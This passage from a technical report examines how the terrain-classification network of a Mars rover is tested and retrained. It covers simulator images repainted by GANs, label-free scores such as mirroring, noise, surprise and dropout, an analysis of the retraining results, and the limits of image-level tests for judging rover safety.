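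A rover team that copied this experiment should report agreement separately for the scenes that failed in simulation. Agreement in 89% of 53 pairs means that about six disagree. If 20 scenes had failed in simulation and all six disagreements were among them, the real images would confirm only 14 of those failures, or 70%. The team could rebuild its simulated scenes in a test yard with sand and slabs of rock, though the materials and light would be Earth's.

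### What the GAN repaints or leaves out

The GAN and the network were trained on the same AI4Mars training set, which limits the failures the search can find even when the generated images look perfect. For example, if someone added crusted sand to MarsSim and labelled it as sand, the network would not be tested on the crust, because the GAN receives only the class "sand" and would render it like the sand in AI4Mars.

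Mistakes in the labels cause a related problem. Where volunteers marked sand as bedrock, both the GAN and the network can learn that bedrock sometimes looks like sand. If the GAN then renders a bedrock area to look like sand and the network classifies it as bedrock, the program counts the answer as correct. The failures the search can find therefore mostly involve unusual arrangements of familiar terrain, or classes that look alike in AI4Mars.

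The simulator's label maps may also be unfamiliar to the GAN. Nearly 45% of the area in AI4Mars is unlabeled, but a simulator labels everything it draws. Nobody knows how well the GAN fills areas that were usually unlabeled in its training maps.

A more immediate worry is that the picture may not match its map. Attaoui and Pastore give the example of a small rock that the GAN leaves out. Because Pix2PixHD works directly from the labels, they expect it to leave things out less often than a GAN that starts from the rendered image. But Attaoui and colleagues suspect that distant cars disappeared when Pix2PixHD generated the city street images. If a rock disappears this way, a network that correctly reports no rock gets a low score.

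A third method in the city experiment, TACTIC, shows how badly such a mismatch can distort a result. TACTIC uses another GAN to change the weather in real photographs. (The researchers didn't use it for Mars, where rain and snow make little sense.) Under rain and daytime snow, the median IoU for cars fell to 0.10, but no cars are visible in those pictures, so the low score isn't evidence of a serious weakness in the network.

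For the city streets, Attaoui and colleagues added a filter to DESIGNATE that discards a GAN image if the network's score on it is more than 0.1 below its score on the simulator's image of the same view. They left the filter out for Mars because they saw no GAN images there that were less realistic than the simulator's. But a realistic image can still lack a rock that is on its map. The filter wouldn't have helped much, though, because it relies on the network doing well on the simulator's images, and the network often does badly on MarsSim's.

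Mismatches between images and their label maps are more common in the search results than in the GAN's output as a whole, because a mismatch lowers the mIoU and the search favours low mIoU. If 2% of all GAN images don't match their maps, the share among the lowest-scoring archived images could be much higher. A team could measure that share by asking experts to mark the terrain in a sample of those images without seeing the label maps. Riccio and Tonella's tests of five image generators give reason to expect some mismatches. Automated validators accepted 84% of the generated images, but the images did not always keep their expected labels.

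### Using the failures in a safety case

Once people have confirmed that a failing image is a fair test, it is evidence of a weakness in the network. Engineers then look for what the failing images have in common. *Simulator based Explanation and Debugging of Hazard triggering Events*, a 2023 paper, calls shared characteristics such as low illumination "hazard-triggering events" and warns that finding them by eye is laborious and error-prone. Attaoui and Pastore recommend that engineers use software to group similar images and then inspect a few from each group, perhaps five.

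For each group, the engineers decide whether the error is acceptable. An error may be acceptable if the situation is very unlikely or the error is harmless, as when the network classifies sand as rock and the rover makes a small detour. Classifying sand as soil would be unacceptable. If an error is unacceptable, the team can retrain the network, exclude that kind of terrain from the operating conditions or have planners mark it as a keep-out zone. In the terms of Bloomfield and colleagues, each confirmed weakness is a defeater that the engineers have to address in the safety case.

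The archive doesn't show how often the rover will meet these situations, which Attaoui and colleagues leave to the engineers' knowledge of the domain. As with the clean dunes and patchy sand earlier, the failure rate depends on how common each kind of scene is on the real route. The archive rule also discards how common each scene was in the simulator. Suppose a simulated plain offers 1,000 views, of which 990 look alike and cause no failures, while the other 10 all differ and all cause failures. An archive of every distinct kind of scene would hold 11 images, and the network would fail on 10 of them, or 91%, although its failure rate over the plain is 1%.

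The Mars results show the same effect. If a failure means an mIoU below 0.33, the network failed on about a quarter of the images in DESIGNATE's archive, somewhere between 5% and 25% of the random images made with the same simulator and GAN, and more than a quarter of the real photographs. Random placement gives an unbiased failure rate for the simulator, but only for positions drawn the way the program draws them, and a rover's planners choose their routes quite differently.

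A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either. The 3/n bound for tests without failures assumes a random sample, and here each view depends on the ones before it. A thousand deliberate attempts to make the network fail may well be stronger evidence than a thousand random views, but only if the search is good at finding weaknesses. A team could test this by training a copy of the network without any images of, say, patchy sand, checking on real photographs that the copy fails there, and running the search on it. If ten runs missed this weakness, finding no failures in the real network would be very weak evidence that it has none.

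## Testing when the simulator gives no labels

DESIGNATE can score a picture only because MarsSim supplies a label map. PANGU and SurRender list no terrain classes among their outputs, so a team using either one could generate thousands of pictures and still have no way to count the network's mistakes. Software testers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether an output is right or wrong, and *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) says the problem arises when checking a result is extremely difficult or impossible.

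Attaoui and Pastore designed ORBIT (Oracle-based Iterative Testing) for simulators that give no labels. It searches in the same way as DESIGNATE, but it uses a score computed from the network's own behaviour instead of comparing the network's output with a label map. They tried four of these scores on the same Mars network.

### Checking a relation instead of an answer

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how the answer should change when the input changes. A program that squares numbers should give the same result for 7 and −7, so if the two results differ, the program has a fault. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed this idea, metamorphic testing, in a 1998 report that is now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). Its main attraction is that it saves effort. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one relation of this kind can check any number of automatically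 generated tests without labels.

Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020), in *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, write the relation as

f(g(X)) = h(f(X))

Here f is the program, X is the input, g is the change to the input and h is the matching change to the output. For a terrain network, g could flip a photograph left to right, and h would flip the predicted classes the same way. If the network finds sand on the left of the photograph, it should find the same sand on the right of the mirror image.

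A disagreement proves that the network has made an error. Let e₁ be the share of pixels that the network gets wrong in the original, e₂ the share it gets wrong in the mirror image, and d the share on which the two predictions differ once one of them has been flipped back. Wherever they differ, at least one is wrong, so

d ≤ e₁ + e₂

If the predictions for the two pictures differ on 20% of pixels, the average error over the two pictures is at least 10%. This disagreement gives no upper limit on the error, because the predictions can match on every pixel and still be wrong everywhere.

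Metamorphic tests also work on real photographs. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) recommends them for software that estimates body poses, because labelling its images by hand is expensive. A rover team could use stereo pairs, which show the same ground from slightly different positions. The network should give each matched point the same class in both images, and the team could check this on thousands of unlabelled images from Mars.

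### Four scores that need no labels

**Mirroring.** ORBIT's first score is the mirror test, with mIoU as the measure of agreement:

F_mirror = mIoU(mirror(P(I)), P(mirror(I)))

I is the picture and P(I) is the network's prediction for it. The flipped prediction replaces the label map. The search looks for low values, which mean that the network's predictions are inconsistent with each other.

**Noise.** The second score compares predictions before and after adding random noise to the picture:

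F_noise = mIoU(P(I), P(I + noise))

Attaoui and Pastore used noise with a variance of 0.1. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.32, which is much more noise than a healthy camera adds.

A network that has never seen mirrored or noisy images may do badly on them for that reason alone. The researchers therefore retrained one copy of the network for 20 rounds on a mixture of normal and mirrored images, and another on normal and noisy ones, and used these copies to compute the two scores. This meant they were searching for weaknesses in slightly different networks from the original. Many networks are already trained on mirrored images, and a team using one could skip the retraining for the mirror test.

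They rejected several other changes: blur, brightness and contrast, because a system's image quality may not be expected to vary; rotation and scaling, because the camera's set-up may not change; and weather, because it may not apply. These reasons are weaker for a rover than for many other machines, because dust settles on its lens, the light changes through the day, and the camera tilts whenever a wheel rolls over a stone.

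**Surprise adequacy.** The third score measures how unfamiliar a picture is to the network. Each neuron, or computing unit, outputs a number called its activation, and the list of activations shows how the network processed the picture. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare this list with the lists from the training images:

DSA = a / b

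The DSA is a divided by b, where a is the distance from the new picture to the closest training image that the network puts in the same class, and b is the distance from that training image to the closest one in any other class. If a is 2 and b is 10, the DSA is 0.2 and the picture is familiar. If a is 12 instead, the DSA is 1.2, and the picture is farther from that training image than the closest image in another class is.

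This definition assumes one class per image, but terrain images contain several. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) handled the same problem in road images from Hyundai by measuring surprise for each pixel and averaging it over each class, using two related measures instead of DSA. More surprising images tended to have lower IoU, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.72 for lanes, road markings, road surface and vehicles, but only about −0.2 for "void", a class that lumped together everything beside the road. Surprise might predict IoU as poorly for sand and soil in AI4Mars, where volunteers gave similar ground different labels.

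The Hyundai team used surprise to decide which images people should label. When they left the least surprising half unlabelled, fewer than 5% of those images had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. The method is useful during development, but a failure rate near 5% among unchecked images is far too high for a requirement of one failure in 1,000.

**Monte Carlo dropout.** The last score measures how much the network's predictions vary when parts of it are switched off. Dropout disables randomly chosen neurons, usually during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed how to use it afterwards to estimate a network's uncertainty. The network classifies the same picture several times, each time with different neurons disabled, and a program computes the variance for each pixel:

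variance = (1/M) × Σ (Pₜ − P̄)²

M is the number of repetitions, Pₜ is the prediction in repetition t, and P̄ is the mean prediction. ORBIT repeats the prediction five times and averages the variance over all pixels in the picture. If the five probabilities of sand at one pixel are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, their mean is 0.6 and their variance is 0.068. If all five are close to 0.03, the variance is almost zero, whether or not the pixel shows sand.

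### Two scores that seem to point the wrong way

ORBIT's search, like DESIGNATE's, minimises a score. This works for mirroring and noise, because low agreement suggests errors. But Attaoui and Pastore print the DSA itself as the score to minimise. Taken literally, the search would rank a picture with a DSA of 0.2 above one with 1.2, and so would collect the most familiar pictures, although Attaoui and Pastore want unfamiliar ones. The dropout formula has the same problem, since minimising the variance favours pictures on which the network's predictions hardly vary.

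The program may have inverted the scores, even though the formulas don't show this. There is good evidence of it for the dropout score. When a different GAN produced a lower dropout score, Attaoui and Pastore called it an improvement and suggested that the pictures had made the network more uncertain. A lower score can only mean more uncertainty if the score is inverted. The median score was also 0.59, which can't be a plain variance of probabilities because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. It could still be a variance of another output, such as class numbers.

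The evidence for surprise is less clear, because the median score of 0.009 can be read in two ways. If it is the DSA itself, the pictures were extremely familiar to the network. If it is an inverted score such as 1 / (1 + DSA), the DSA was about 110 and the pictures were extremely surprising. Attaoui and Pastore have put their replication package online, and anyone reusing either score should check its direction in the code first.

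### What the searches found

The table gives the results of ten runs of each search. The last column is the distance from each picture to its closest neighbour, the measure of variety used for DESIGNATE.

| Search guided by | Lowest quarter scored below | Median mIoU | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.29 | 0.44 | 12.94 |
| Noise | 0.37 | 0.48 | 13.01 |
| Surprise | 0.36 | 0.50 | 13.37 |
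| Dropout | 0.49 | 0.63 | 12.87 |
| Ground truth (DESIGNATE) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 12.77 |
| Nothing (random placement) | 0.44 | 0.64 | 5.88 |

The mirror search found the hardest pictures. In comparisons of one picture from each set, its picture had a lower mIoU than the random one about 69% of the time. It had a lower mIoU than the picture from the search that used ground truth only 55% of the time, a difference that is negligible on Attaoui and Pastore's own scale. A substitute for ground truth is unlikely to work better than ground truth itself, so it seems safest to treat these two searches as equally good here.

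Choosing views by dropout was little better than choosing them at random, winning 53% of comparisons. Attaoui and Pastore suggest this is because an uncertain network may still be right, whereas a mismatch between its outputs for mirror images proves an error. If the dropout score was in fact reversed, that would be a simpler explanation.

The network's agreement with itself under noise (median score 0.18) was much lower than its agreement with the label maps on the same pictures (median mIoU 0.48). The noise must therefore have spoiled many predictions that were at least partly right, so a low noise score reflects heavy noise more than mistakes on the clean picture. For mirroring, the two medians were much closer, at 0.48 and 0.44.

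The distances are weak evidence about which score is best. The archive rule, which random placement lacks, keeps pictures about 12 units apart, so a median slightly above 12 is largely a result of that rule. The significance tests also need caution because they pool thousands of pictures from ten runs as if they were independent.

These results still depended on labels, because Pix2PixHD generated every image from a MarsSim label map, even though the four new scores never used the map. Attaoui and Pastore chose this design so that all the searches used the same GAN and they could compute a true mIoU afterwards. The results therefore show that a search can work without labels in its score when its images are generated from labels.

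### An error that mirroring cannot reveal

Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, 300 of sand on the left and 700 of bedrock on the right. The network labels every pixel as bedrock, in the picture and in its mirror image. The two predictions agree, so the mirror score is 1, the best possible. The true IoU is 700 / 1,000 = 0.70 for bedrock and 0 for sand, which gives an mIoU of 0.35.

Suppose the network finds 240 of the 300 sand pixels in a second picture with the same layout, but only 200 of those 240 in its mirror image, with no false alarms in either. The agreement is 200 / 240 = 0.83 for sand and 760 / 800 = 0.95 for bedrock.

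| | Mirror score | True mIoU | Sand called bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand missed in both pictures | 1.00 | 0.35 | 100% |
| Sand mostly found in both | 0.89 | 0.86 | 20% |

The search ranks the second picture above the first because the second has a lower mirror score. But the second picture just meets the limit of 20% missed sand proposed earlier, while the planner gets no warning of the sand in the first.

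Training the network on mirrored images can make this blind spot larger. It teaches the network to give matching answers, which removes false alarms from the test, but the matching answers can both be wrong.

The other three scores can miss the same error. Added noise may not change the answer, and five repetitions can all return bedrock with high confidence. If volunteers labelled similar sand as bedrock in the training images, the picture isn't surprising to the network either. A crust like the one that trapped Spirit could produce an error that all three scores miss.

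Differential testing gives the same input to two programs and looks for disagreements. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) uses a GAN to generate images for such tests. A second terrain network could therefore help if it made different mistakes from the first, but two networks trained on the same AI4Mars labels would probably share the errors in those labels. A network trained on wheel slip would be a better choice, since its labels come from how the ground behaved.

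### Making realistic pictures without label maps

A team without label maps can't use Pix2PixHD. With MarsSim, it also can't train a GAN on pairs of simulated and real pictures of the same scene, because no such pairs exist. ORBIT therefore uses CycleGAN, which learns from two unrelated collections of images (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017, *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*). Attaoui and Pastore trained it on 15,453 MarsSim pictures and 16,064 AI4Mars photographs.

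CycleGAN trains two translators at once. G turns simulated pictures into realistic ones, and F turns photographs into simulated ones. For each direction, another network tries to tell translated pictures from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it. This alone would not keep the content in place, since G could turn a dune into a convincing picture of an entirely different slope. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a penalty when a picture doesn't survive the round trip:

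cycle loss = average |F(G(x)) − x| + average |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a simulated picture and y is a photograph. The total loss is the sum of the losses from the two contests and ten times this penalty.

A successful round trip doesn't guarantee that G keeps sand looking like sand. Suppose G gives simulated sand the texture of bedrock and simulated bedrock the texture of sand, and F reverses the swap. Every picture then returns unchanged, so the cycle loss is zero. If the two materials are about equally common and form similar shapes, the translated pictures as a group can also look like Mars. This is an extreme case, but smaller changes of the same kind could go unnoticed.

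CycleGAN has one advantage over Pix2PixHD for testing, which is that it starts from the rendered image, so shadows and other lighting effects can carry over into its output. A team could therefore let the search move the Sun as well as the camera.

Attaoui and Pastore did not compute mIoU for the CycleGAN pictures, because these pictures may not match MarsSim's label maps. Instead, they measured how consistent the network's outputs were. The median mirror score was 0.47 with CycleGAN and 0.48 with Pix2PixHD, and the noise scores were 0.17 and 0.18, so the network was about equally inconsistent on both kinds of picture. But distortions introduced by CycleGAN can also make a network's outputs inconsistent, and the scores do not distinguish these cases from real weaknesses in the network.

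Attaoui and Pastore also checked whether the two versions explored the same kinds of scene. For each search, they pooled the results from both GANs and grouped them by label map, which MarsSim still produced in the background. Nearly every group contained at least one picture from each GAN. For the surprise search, 31 of the 34 groups did, and they attribute the exceptions to imprecise grouping. However, one picture is weak evidence that a search has covered a group, and for mirroring and dropout the two GANs distributed their pictures differently across the groups. More importantly, the label maps only show where the simulated camera pointed, so this check can't establish whether CycleGAN then generated the right terrain.

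Experts could check this directly by marking the terrain in a sample of CycleGAN pictures, as suggested earlier for DESIGNATE's. At half an hour per picture, 100 pictures would take 50 hours. CycleGAN could also be replaced by SAEVAE, a translator that Amini and Nejati (2024) developed for driving simulators. Attaoui and Pastore describe SAEVAE as faster than CycleGAN and better at narrowing the gap between simulated and real images.

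This evidence includes no trial with a simulator that lacks labels. MarsSim supplied the label maps for evaluation, and the rule against pictures with at least 70% sky used the share of sky pixels. With SurRender, a team would have to estimate that share some other way, perhaps from its depth maps.

### Diffusion models in place of simulators

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that has been added to real images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Such models could produce Martian landscapes without anyone building a simulated world, and Attaoui and Pastore suggest using their four scores to test networks on these images.

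Most recent work on testing without simulator labels concerns subjects other than planetary rovers. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, combine generative models with driving simulators to test conditions that the simulators lack. Attaoui and Pastore note that Baresi, Hu and colleagues change only parts of the image, such as the background, that should not affect the correct output. This approach suits testing a car's steering better than testing a terrain network, because changing the surface of the ground can change its class. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents HyNeA, which controls what a diffusion model generates without needing a specially prepared dataset. In experiments on several vision tasks, HyNeA revealed more informative failures than earlier generative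 methods.

A diffusion model that generates both a landscape and its label map now looks possible, although Attaoui and Pastore consider it infeasible. *DiffAtlas* (2025) describes a model for medical scans that starts from a noisy image and a noisy label map and cleans them up together, so that the two match. A Martian version would need to learn from labelled photographs. If these came from AI4Mars, the mistakes and gaps in their labels would affect the model's label maps too.

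A diffusion model that generates single pictures would also lack the known scene shape that even a simulator without labels provides. In a simulator, a team can move the camera a metre forward, calculate where each point of ground should reappear, and check that its predicted class stays the same.

### Labelling a few pictures from each group

ORBIT produces an archive of pictures on which the network probably fails, but no labels to confirm the failures. Attaoui and Pastore recommend that engineers inspect about five pictures from each group of similar ones. The engineers therefore have to label those pictures by hand before they can measure the network's error.

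Labelling the generated picture avoids one weakness of DESIGNATE. If the GAN leaves out a rock, the engineer doesn't mark one, and the network isn't penalised for missing it. But the picture doesn't show a real place, so the right answer can only be what the engineers agree it shows. If a patch looks halfway between sand and soil, they can't take another measurement to find out which it is.

The amount of labelling depends heavily on the grouping. The pooled pictures from the two GANs formed 26 groups for mirroring but 123 for noise. Labelling five pictures from each group would mean 130 or 615 pictures, or about 65 or 308 hours at half an hour each. Five is also a small sample, because if the network makes a dangerous error on one in ten pictures in a group, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five shows it. Engineers could use their time better by labelling more pictures from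 groups that contain sand and fewer from groups where a mistake would only cause a detour.

Retraining on the pictures takes more labelling, because Attaoui and Pastore recommend labelling the whole archive first. The mirror search produced 740 pictures, which would take about 370 hours to label at the same pace. They argue that this still takes less effort than labelling new photographs from space, because nobody has to collect the pictures and the search has already picked out likely failures.

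## Retraining on simulated images

A team can also train its network on labelled pictures on which the network fails. If the network misses small rocks scattered over sand, engineers add pictures of such scenes to the training set and train it further. The retrained network then has to do better on photographs from Mars, and it enters the safety case as a new, untested network.

### What the extra training changed

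To retrain the Mars network, Attaoui and colleagues added the images from one run of DESIGNATE, each with its MarsSim label map, to the 16,064 AI4Mars photographs from the original training. They then trained the network for another 100 epochs, or passes through the enlarged set. A run produced 764 images on average, so simulated images made up about 4.5% of that set. They retrained the network this way for each of ten runs and tested the ten resulting networks on the 966 real test images. Attaoui and Pastore repeated the procedure with ORBIT's images, which also had label maps because Pix2PixHD generated them in this comparison.

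Longer training can change a network even without new images, so both works also train the same network for 100 more epochs on the real photographs alone, as a control. The table gives the mIoU on the real test images, including the 5th percentile and third quartile.

| Images in the extra training | 5th percentile | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training (original network) | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
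| Real photographs alone | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Real and random simulated | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Real and ORBIT (mirroring) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Real and DESIGNATE | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Retraining on DESIGNATE's images raised the median by 0.09, but the control, which was longer training on real photographs, also raised it by 0.03. With ORBIT's images the median was only 0.03 above the control. Attaoui and Pastore use an effect-size scale on which 0.50 means no difference and anything below 0.56 is negligible. Compared with the control, DESIGNATE's effect size is 0.56 and ORBIT's is 0.53.

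The worst images matter most for safety, and simulated images improved results on them very little. DESIGNATE raised the 5th percentile of mIoU from 0.01 to 0.19, but the control, which was trained longer on real photographs alone, reached 0.17. ORBIT reached 0.20, which is also a small gain over the control. Attaoui and Pastore compare ORBIT with random simulated images, which reached 0.11, and argue that the increase may eliminate most critical failures if these happen at an mIoU below 0.10. The control was already well above that threshold. Random simulated images did worse than the control, so adding them without a search seems to have cancelled some of the benefit of longer training.

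The lowest score on any test image stayed at 0.00 with every set of simulated images and rose to 0.01 with real photographs alone. After each kind of retraining, the network therefore still got almost nothing right on at least one test image, unless that image was labeled incorrectly.

The highest scores fell after retraining. The original network scored at least 0.77 on its best quarter of the images, but after retraining that threshold dropped to between 0.63 and 0.69, so some images that the original network had segmented well must have scored worse. The drop was largest after retraining on real photographs alone, which is why the average in that case stayed at 0.49 even though the lowest scores improved.

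A lower mIoU can have a harmless cause. Suppose an image shows 1,000 pixels of soil and the retrained network classifies 20 of them as sand. The IoU is 0.98 for soil and 0 for sand, so the mIoU drops from 1 to 0.49 if the program counts every class that appears in the prediction. This mistake would at most cause the rover to make a detour. But the mIoU could also drop because the network now misses sand that it used to find. The published results don't include the IoU for each class or a dangerous miss rate, so readers can't tell which of the two happened.

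There is also some doubt about the original network's first quartile. It is 0.26 in the tables of both works, but the text gives 0.1 in Attaoui and Pastore and 1% in Attaoui and colleagues. The 1% equals the 5th percentile in the tables, so it may have been reported by mistake. If 0.1 were right, DESIGNATE would have raised the first quartile by 0.28 instead of 0.12. Its lead over the control would still be 0.05, so that comparison is safer to use.

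The 966 images in the retraining test may be only 322 different photographs, each included three times. AI4Mars has 322 expert-labelled test images, and Olivi, Santero Mormile and Tartaglione (2025) mention in *Efficient Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Space Applications* that the dataset supplies the labels for these images in three versions, which differ in how many people had to agree on a pixel. If the test includes all three versions, the 5th percentile depends on about 16 different photographs instead of 48.

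### Whether the images have to look real

Attaoui and colleagues conclude that raw simulator images are less effective for retraining than realistic ones. Their strongest evidence comes from the version of DESIGNATE without a GAN. Retraining on its images gave a median of 0.46, slightly below the control, and an average of 0.47, worse than the original network.

Results from DeepJanus, the older search method, are evidence against this conclusion. Retraining on its raw MarsSim images gave a median of 0.50 and a 5th percentile of 0.19, almost the same as retraining on its images with the GAN (0.50 and 0.20). Raw images from the same simulator therefore did harm when DESIGNATE selected them but not when DeepJanus did. DESIGNATE without the GAN picked the views on which the network scored lowest, and these may include more of MarsSim's least realistic images. That would fit the suspicion that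 many of its failures were false, although nobody has checked the images one by one.

Retraining worked much better on city streets. The median IoU for cars rose from 0.82 to 0.90 with DESIGNATE's images and to 0.84 with real photographs alone. DESIGNATE's images also raised the third quartile, and they raised the 5th percentile from 0.00 to 0.34, while every other kind of extra training left it at 0.00. This may be partly because the city network had only 2,975 real training images, so the simulated ones made up about a fifth of the enlarged set. Raw images from AirSim, the more realistic simulator, also helped a little, raising the median to 0.86.

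Neither work tests the effect of labelling the same number of additional real photographs, which is the alternative a mission would have to weigh. At half an hour per image, labelling 764 photographs would take about 380 hours. If adding them raised the median by more than 0.06 over the control, they would be a better choice than the simulated images for a team that can do the labelling.

### Which labels the CycleGAN images carried

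ORBIT is meant for simulators without label maps, so its most relevant retraining result uses CycleGAN, which works from the rendered picture. With the mirror search, the median was 0.51 and the 5th percentile 0.21, almost the same as with Pix2PixHD. But retraining needs a label for every pixel, and Attaoui and Pastore don't state where the labels for these images came from.

The labels for the CycleGAN images probably came from MarsSim, which still produced a label map for every view. The four Pix2PixHD searches together collected about 3,000 images per run, or 30,000 in ten runs. If the CycleGAN archives were of similar size, labelling them by hand would have taken about 15,000 hours. However, MarsSim's maps may not match every CycleGAN image.

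If the labels came from MarsSim, the experiment doesn't show that a team can retrain without label maps. A team using PANGU would have to label its images by hand and might get better or worse results. The similar scores suggest that any mismatches didn't ruin the training, but the evidence is weak because over 90% of the training images were real photographs with their usual labels.

### From a synthetic Moon to real photographs

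Olivi and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images before using any real ones. They started with 9,766 synthetic lunar landscapes that researchers at Keio University had made from orbital height data. They tested on real photographs of the Moon, on AI4Mars and on MarsData-V2, a set of 835 labelled Curiosity images. They used three classes for all of these: rocks, terrain and sky.

Two versions of the network had nearly the same balanced accuracy on new synthetic images, 95.0% for the one built on ResNet-18 and 95.2% for the one built on VGG19. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class's pixels that the network finds, averaged over the classes. On real photographs of the Moon, the ResNet-18 version scored 82.1% and the VGG19 version only 70.1%, a difference that did not appear in the synthetic test. The dataset contains 36 real Moon photographs, which Olivi and colleagues divided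 among training, validation and testing, so the test probably used fewer than a dozen.

The next table follows the ResNet-18 version through further training on real images of each kind.

| Training | Parameters trained on real images | Real Moon | AI4Mars | MarsData-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Moon only | None | 82.1% | 34.1% | 57.6% |
| Real images only | All | 85.4% | 87.9% | 87.0% |
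| Synthetic, then real | All | 92.7% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| Synthetic, then real, with adapters | 9.9% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Same, keeping the most useful adapters | 0.8% | 89.5% | 80.3% | 90.6% |

A network that gave every pixel the same class would score 33.3%, so the network trained only on synthetic Moon images was almost useless on AI4Mars. The labels make the failure look worse than it was, because AI4Mars doesn't mark the sky. Olivi and colleagues instead used its mask for everything more than 30 metres away as the sky class, so a network lost points for correctly recognising distant ground.

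Synthetic images did help as a first stage of training. Compared with training on real images only, they added 7.3 percentage points on the Moon, 6.5 on MarsData-V2 and 2.6 on AI4Mars, where they are least needed because the dataset already has about 18,100 real images.

The adapters in the last two rows are small additions that correct the output of existing layers. They exist because the link to a rover is slow, and a full update of this network takes 55 megabytes. If an existing layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, the adapter adds a correction computed from the result. Leaving out some scaling terms,

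corrected output = W x + A (W x) = (I + A) W x

where A holds the adapter's weights and I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Training adjusts A (and the scaling terms) and leaves W alone. For a layer with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and filters 3 pixels square, W has 36,864 weights and A has 4,096. Once the update arrives, the rover's computer can multiply (I + A) by W and store the product, so the network returns to its original size and speed.

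Olivi and colleagues then ranked the adapters by their average squared weight and kept only the most important. For MarsData-V2, they kept 18 of 27 adapters, which made the update 0.82 megabytes. They report that the selection lowered performance by about half a percentage point, but on AI4Mars the drop was 9.7 points with ResNet-18 and 4.5 with VGG19.

None of these scores measures how well a network identifies loose sand. Olivi and colleagues merged sand, soil, bedrock and unlabelled pixels into one terrain class, so a network could confuse sand with bedrock everywhere and still score 100%.

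### What has to be tested again

A small update may still need extensive testing. The adapters for MarsData-V2 contain fewer than 1% as many parameters as the network, yet they raised its score from 57.6% to 90.6%. An update of that size could presumably do as much damage, so the number of parameters sent is a poor guide to how much of the existing evidence remains valid.

After any retraining, the team has to rerun the tests on the exact network it intends to fly, because the old results apply to a network that is no longer in use. The average result from ten retrained networks is not a substitute, since one of the ten may have lost an ability that the others kept. The hazard analysis and the labels on the test photographs remain valid because they describe the rover and the ground, so repeating a test on labelled images takes only computing time.

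The new test has to compare the two networks image by image. Suppose the old network failed on 50 of 1,000 sand patches and the new one fails on 30. Retraining may have fixed 20 failures and broken nothing, or it may have fixed 45 and caused 25 new ones. The failure rate is 3% either way, but in the second case the rover is in danger on 25 patches it used to handle safely. If planners have learned to trust the network on that kind of ground, the change could be worse than it looks from the totals. The fall in the third quartile on AI4Mars is a reason to expect some new failures of this kind.

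If the planner uses the network's confidence as a safeguard, the team also has to recheck the confidence estimates, because further training can make a network more certain of its mistakes.

Repeated testing on the same photographs creates a problem of its own. A network that fails on exactly one patch in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of passing the test on 3,000 patches. If the team retrains ten times and flies the first version that passes, and each version is really no better than this, the chance that at least one passes by luck can reach

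1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

One remedy is to keep a final set of labelled images that the team uses only once. Another is to set a limit of ten attempts in advance and allow each a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, which raises the number of patches needed from about 3,000 to about 5,300.

### Separate simulators for training and testing

A network retrained on MarsSim images will probably do better on new MarsSim images whether or not it has improved on Mars. Suppose the simulator draws ripples on all its sand. Retraining teaches the network to identify sand by its ripples, so it finds the sand in every new simulated image but misses smooth sand on Mars. Rendering another 10,000 images wouldn't expose the error, because none of them would contain smooth sand.

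Attaoui and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the retrained networks on real photographs. A team worried about rare hazards won't have enough photographs of them and will want simulated tests as well. These should come from a second simulator whose makers developed its terrain, textures and labelling rules independently. The team also shouldn't pass both simulators' images through the same GAN, because that would give them the same textures.

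A second simulator is hard to find. MARE could be used to test for boulders, but of the five simulators compared earlier, only MarsSim has the labels to test for sand. A team could instead render scenes in PANGU and label a sample by hand, which is slow but keeps the test separate from the training.

A team with only one simulator can at least divide each group of similar failures, retrain on one part and test on the other. If the network still fails on the held-back images, retraining hasn't fixed the weakness even in simulation. If it passes, the team still needs to test it on real photographs of that kind of terrain. Labeling sixty independent photographs would take about 30 hours. If the network failed on none of them, the team could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on that terrain is below 5%.

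## Simulating the whole driving system, and limiting what a wrong prediction can do

A network can pass every test on photographs and still lead a rover into sand, because those tests leave out the route, the planner and the wheels. Suppose network A misses ten patches of sand beside the planned path, while network B misses only one, which lies across it. B has the better image score, but its error gets the rover stuck.

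On a moving rover, each prediction also affects the next picture. In a test on stored photographs, the tenth image is the same whatever the network made of the ninth. On a rover, a false rock in the ninth picture makes the planner turn, and the tenth picture then shows ground that the original route would have avoided. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write this loop as

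x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(h(s(x_t, e))))

Here x_t is the rover's position and heading at step t, and e is the light and terrain. The camera s turns these into a picture, the network h turns the picture into a prediction, the planner and controller g turn the prediction into a command, and f gives the resulting movement. An image test covers only h.

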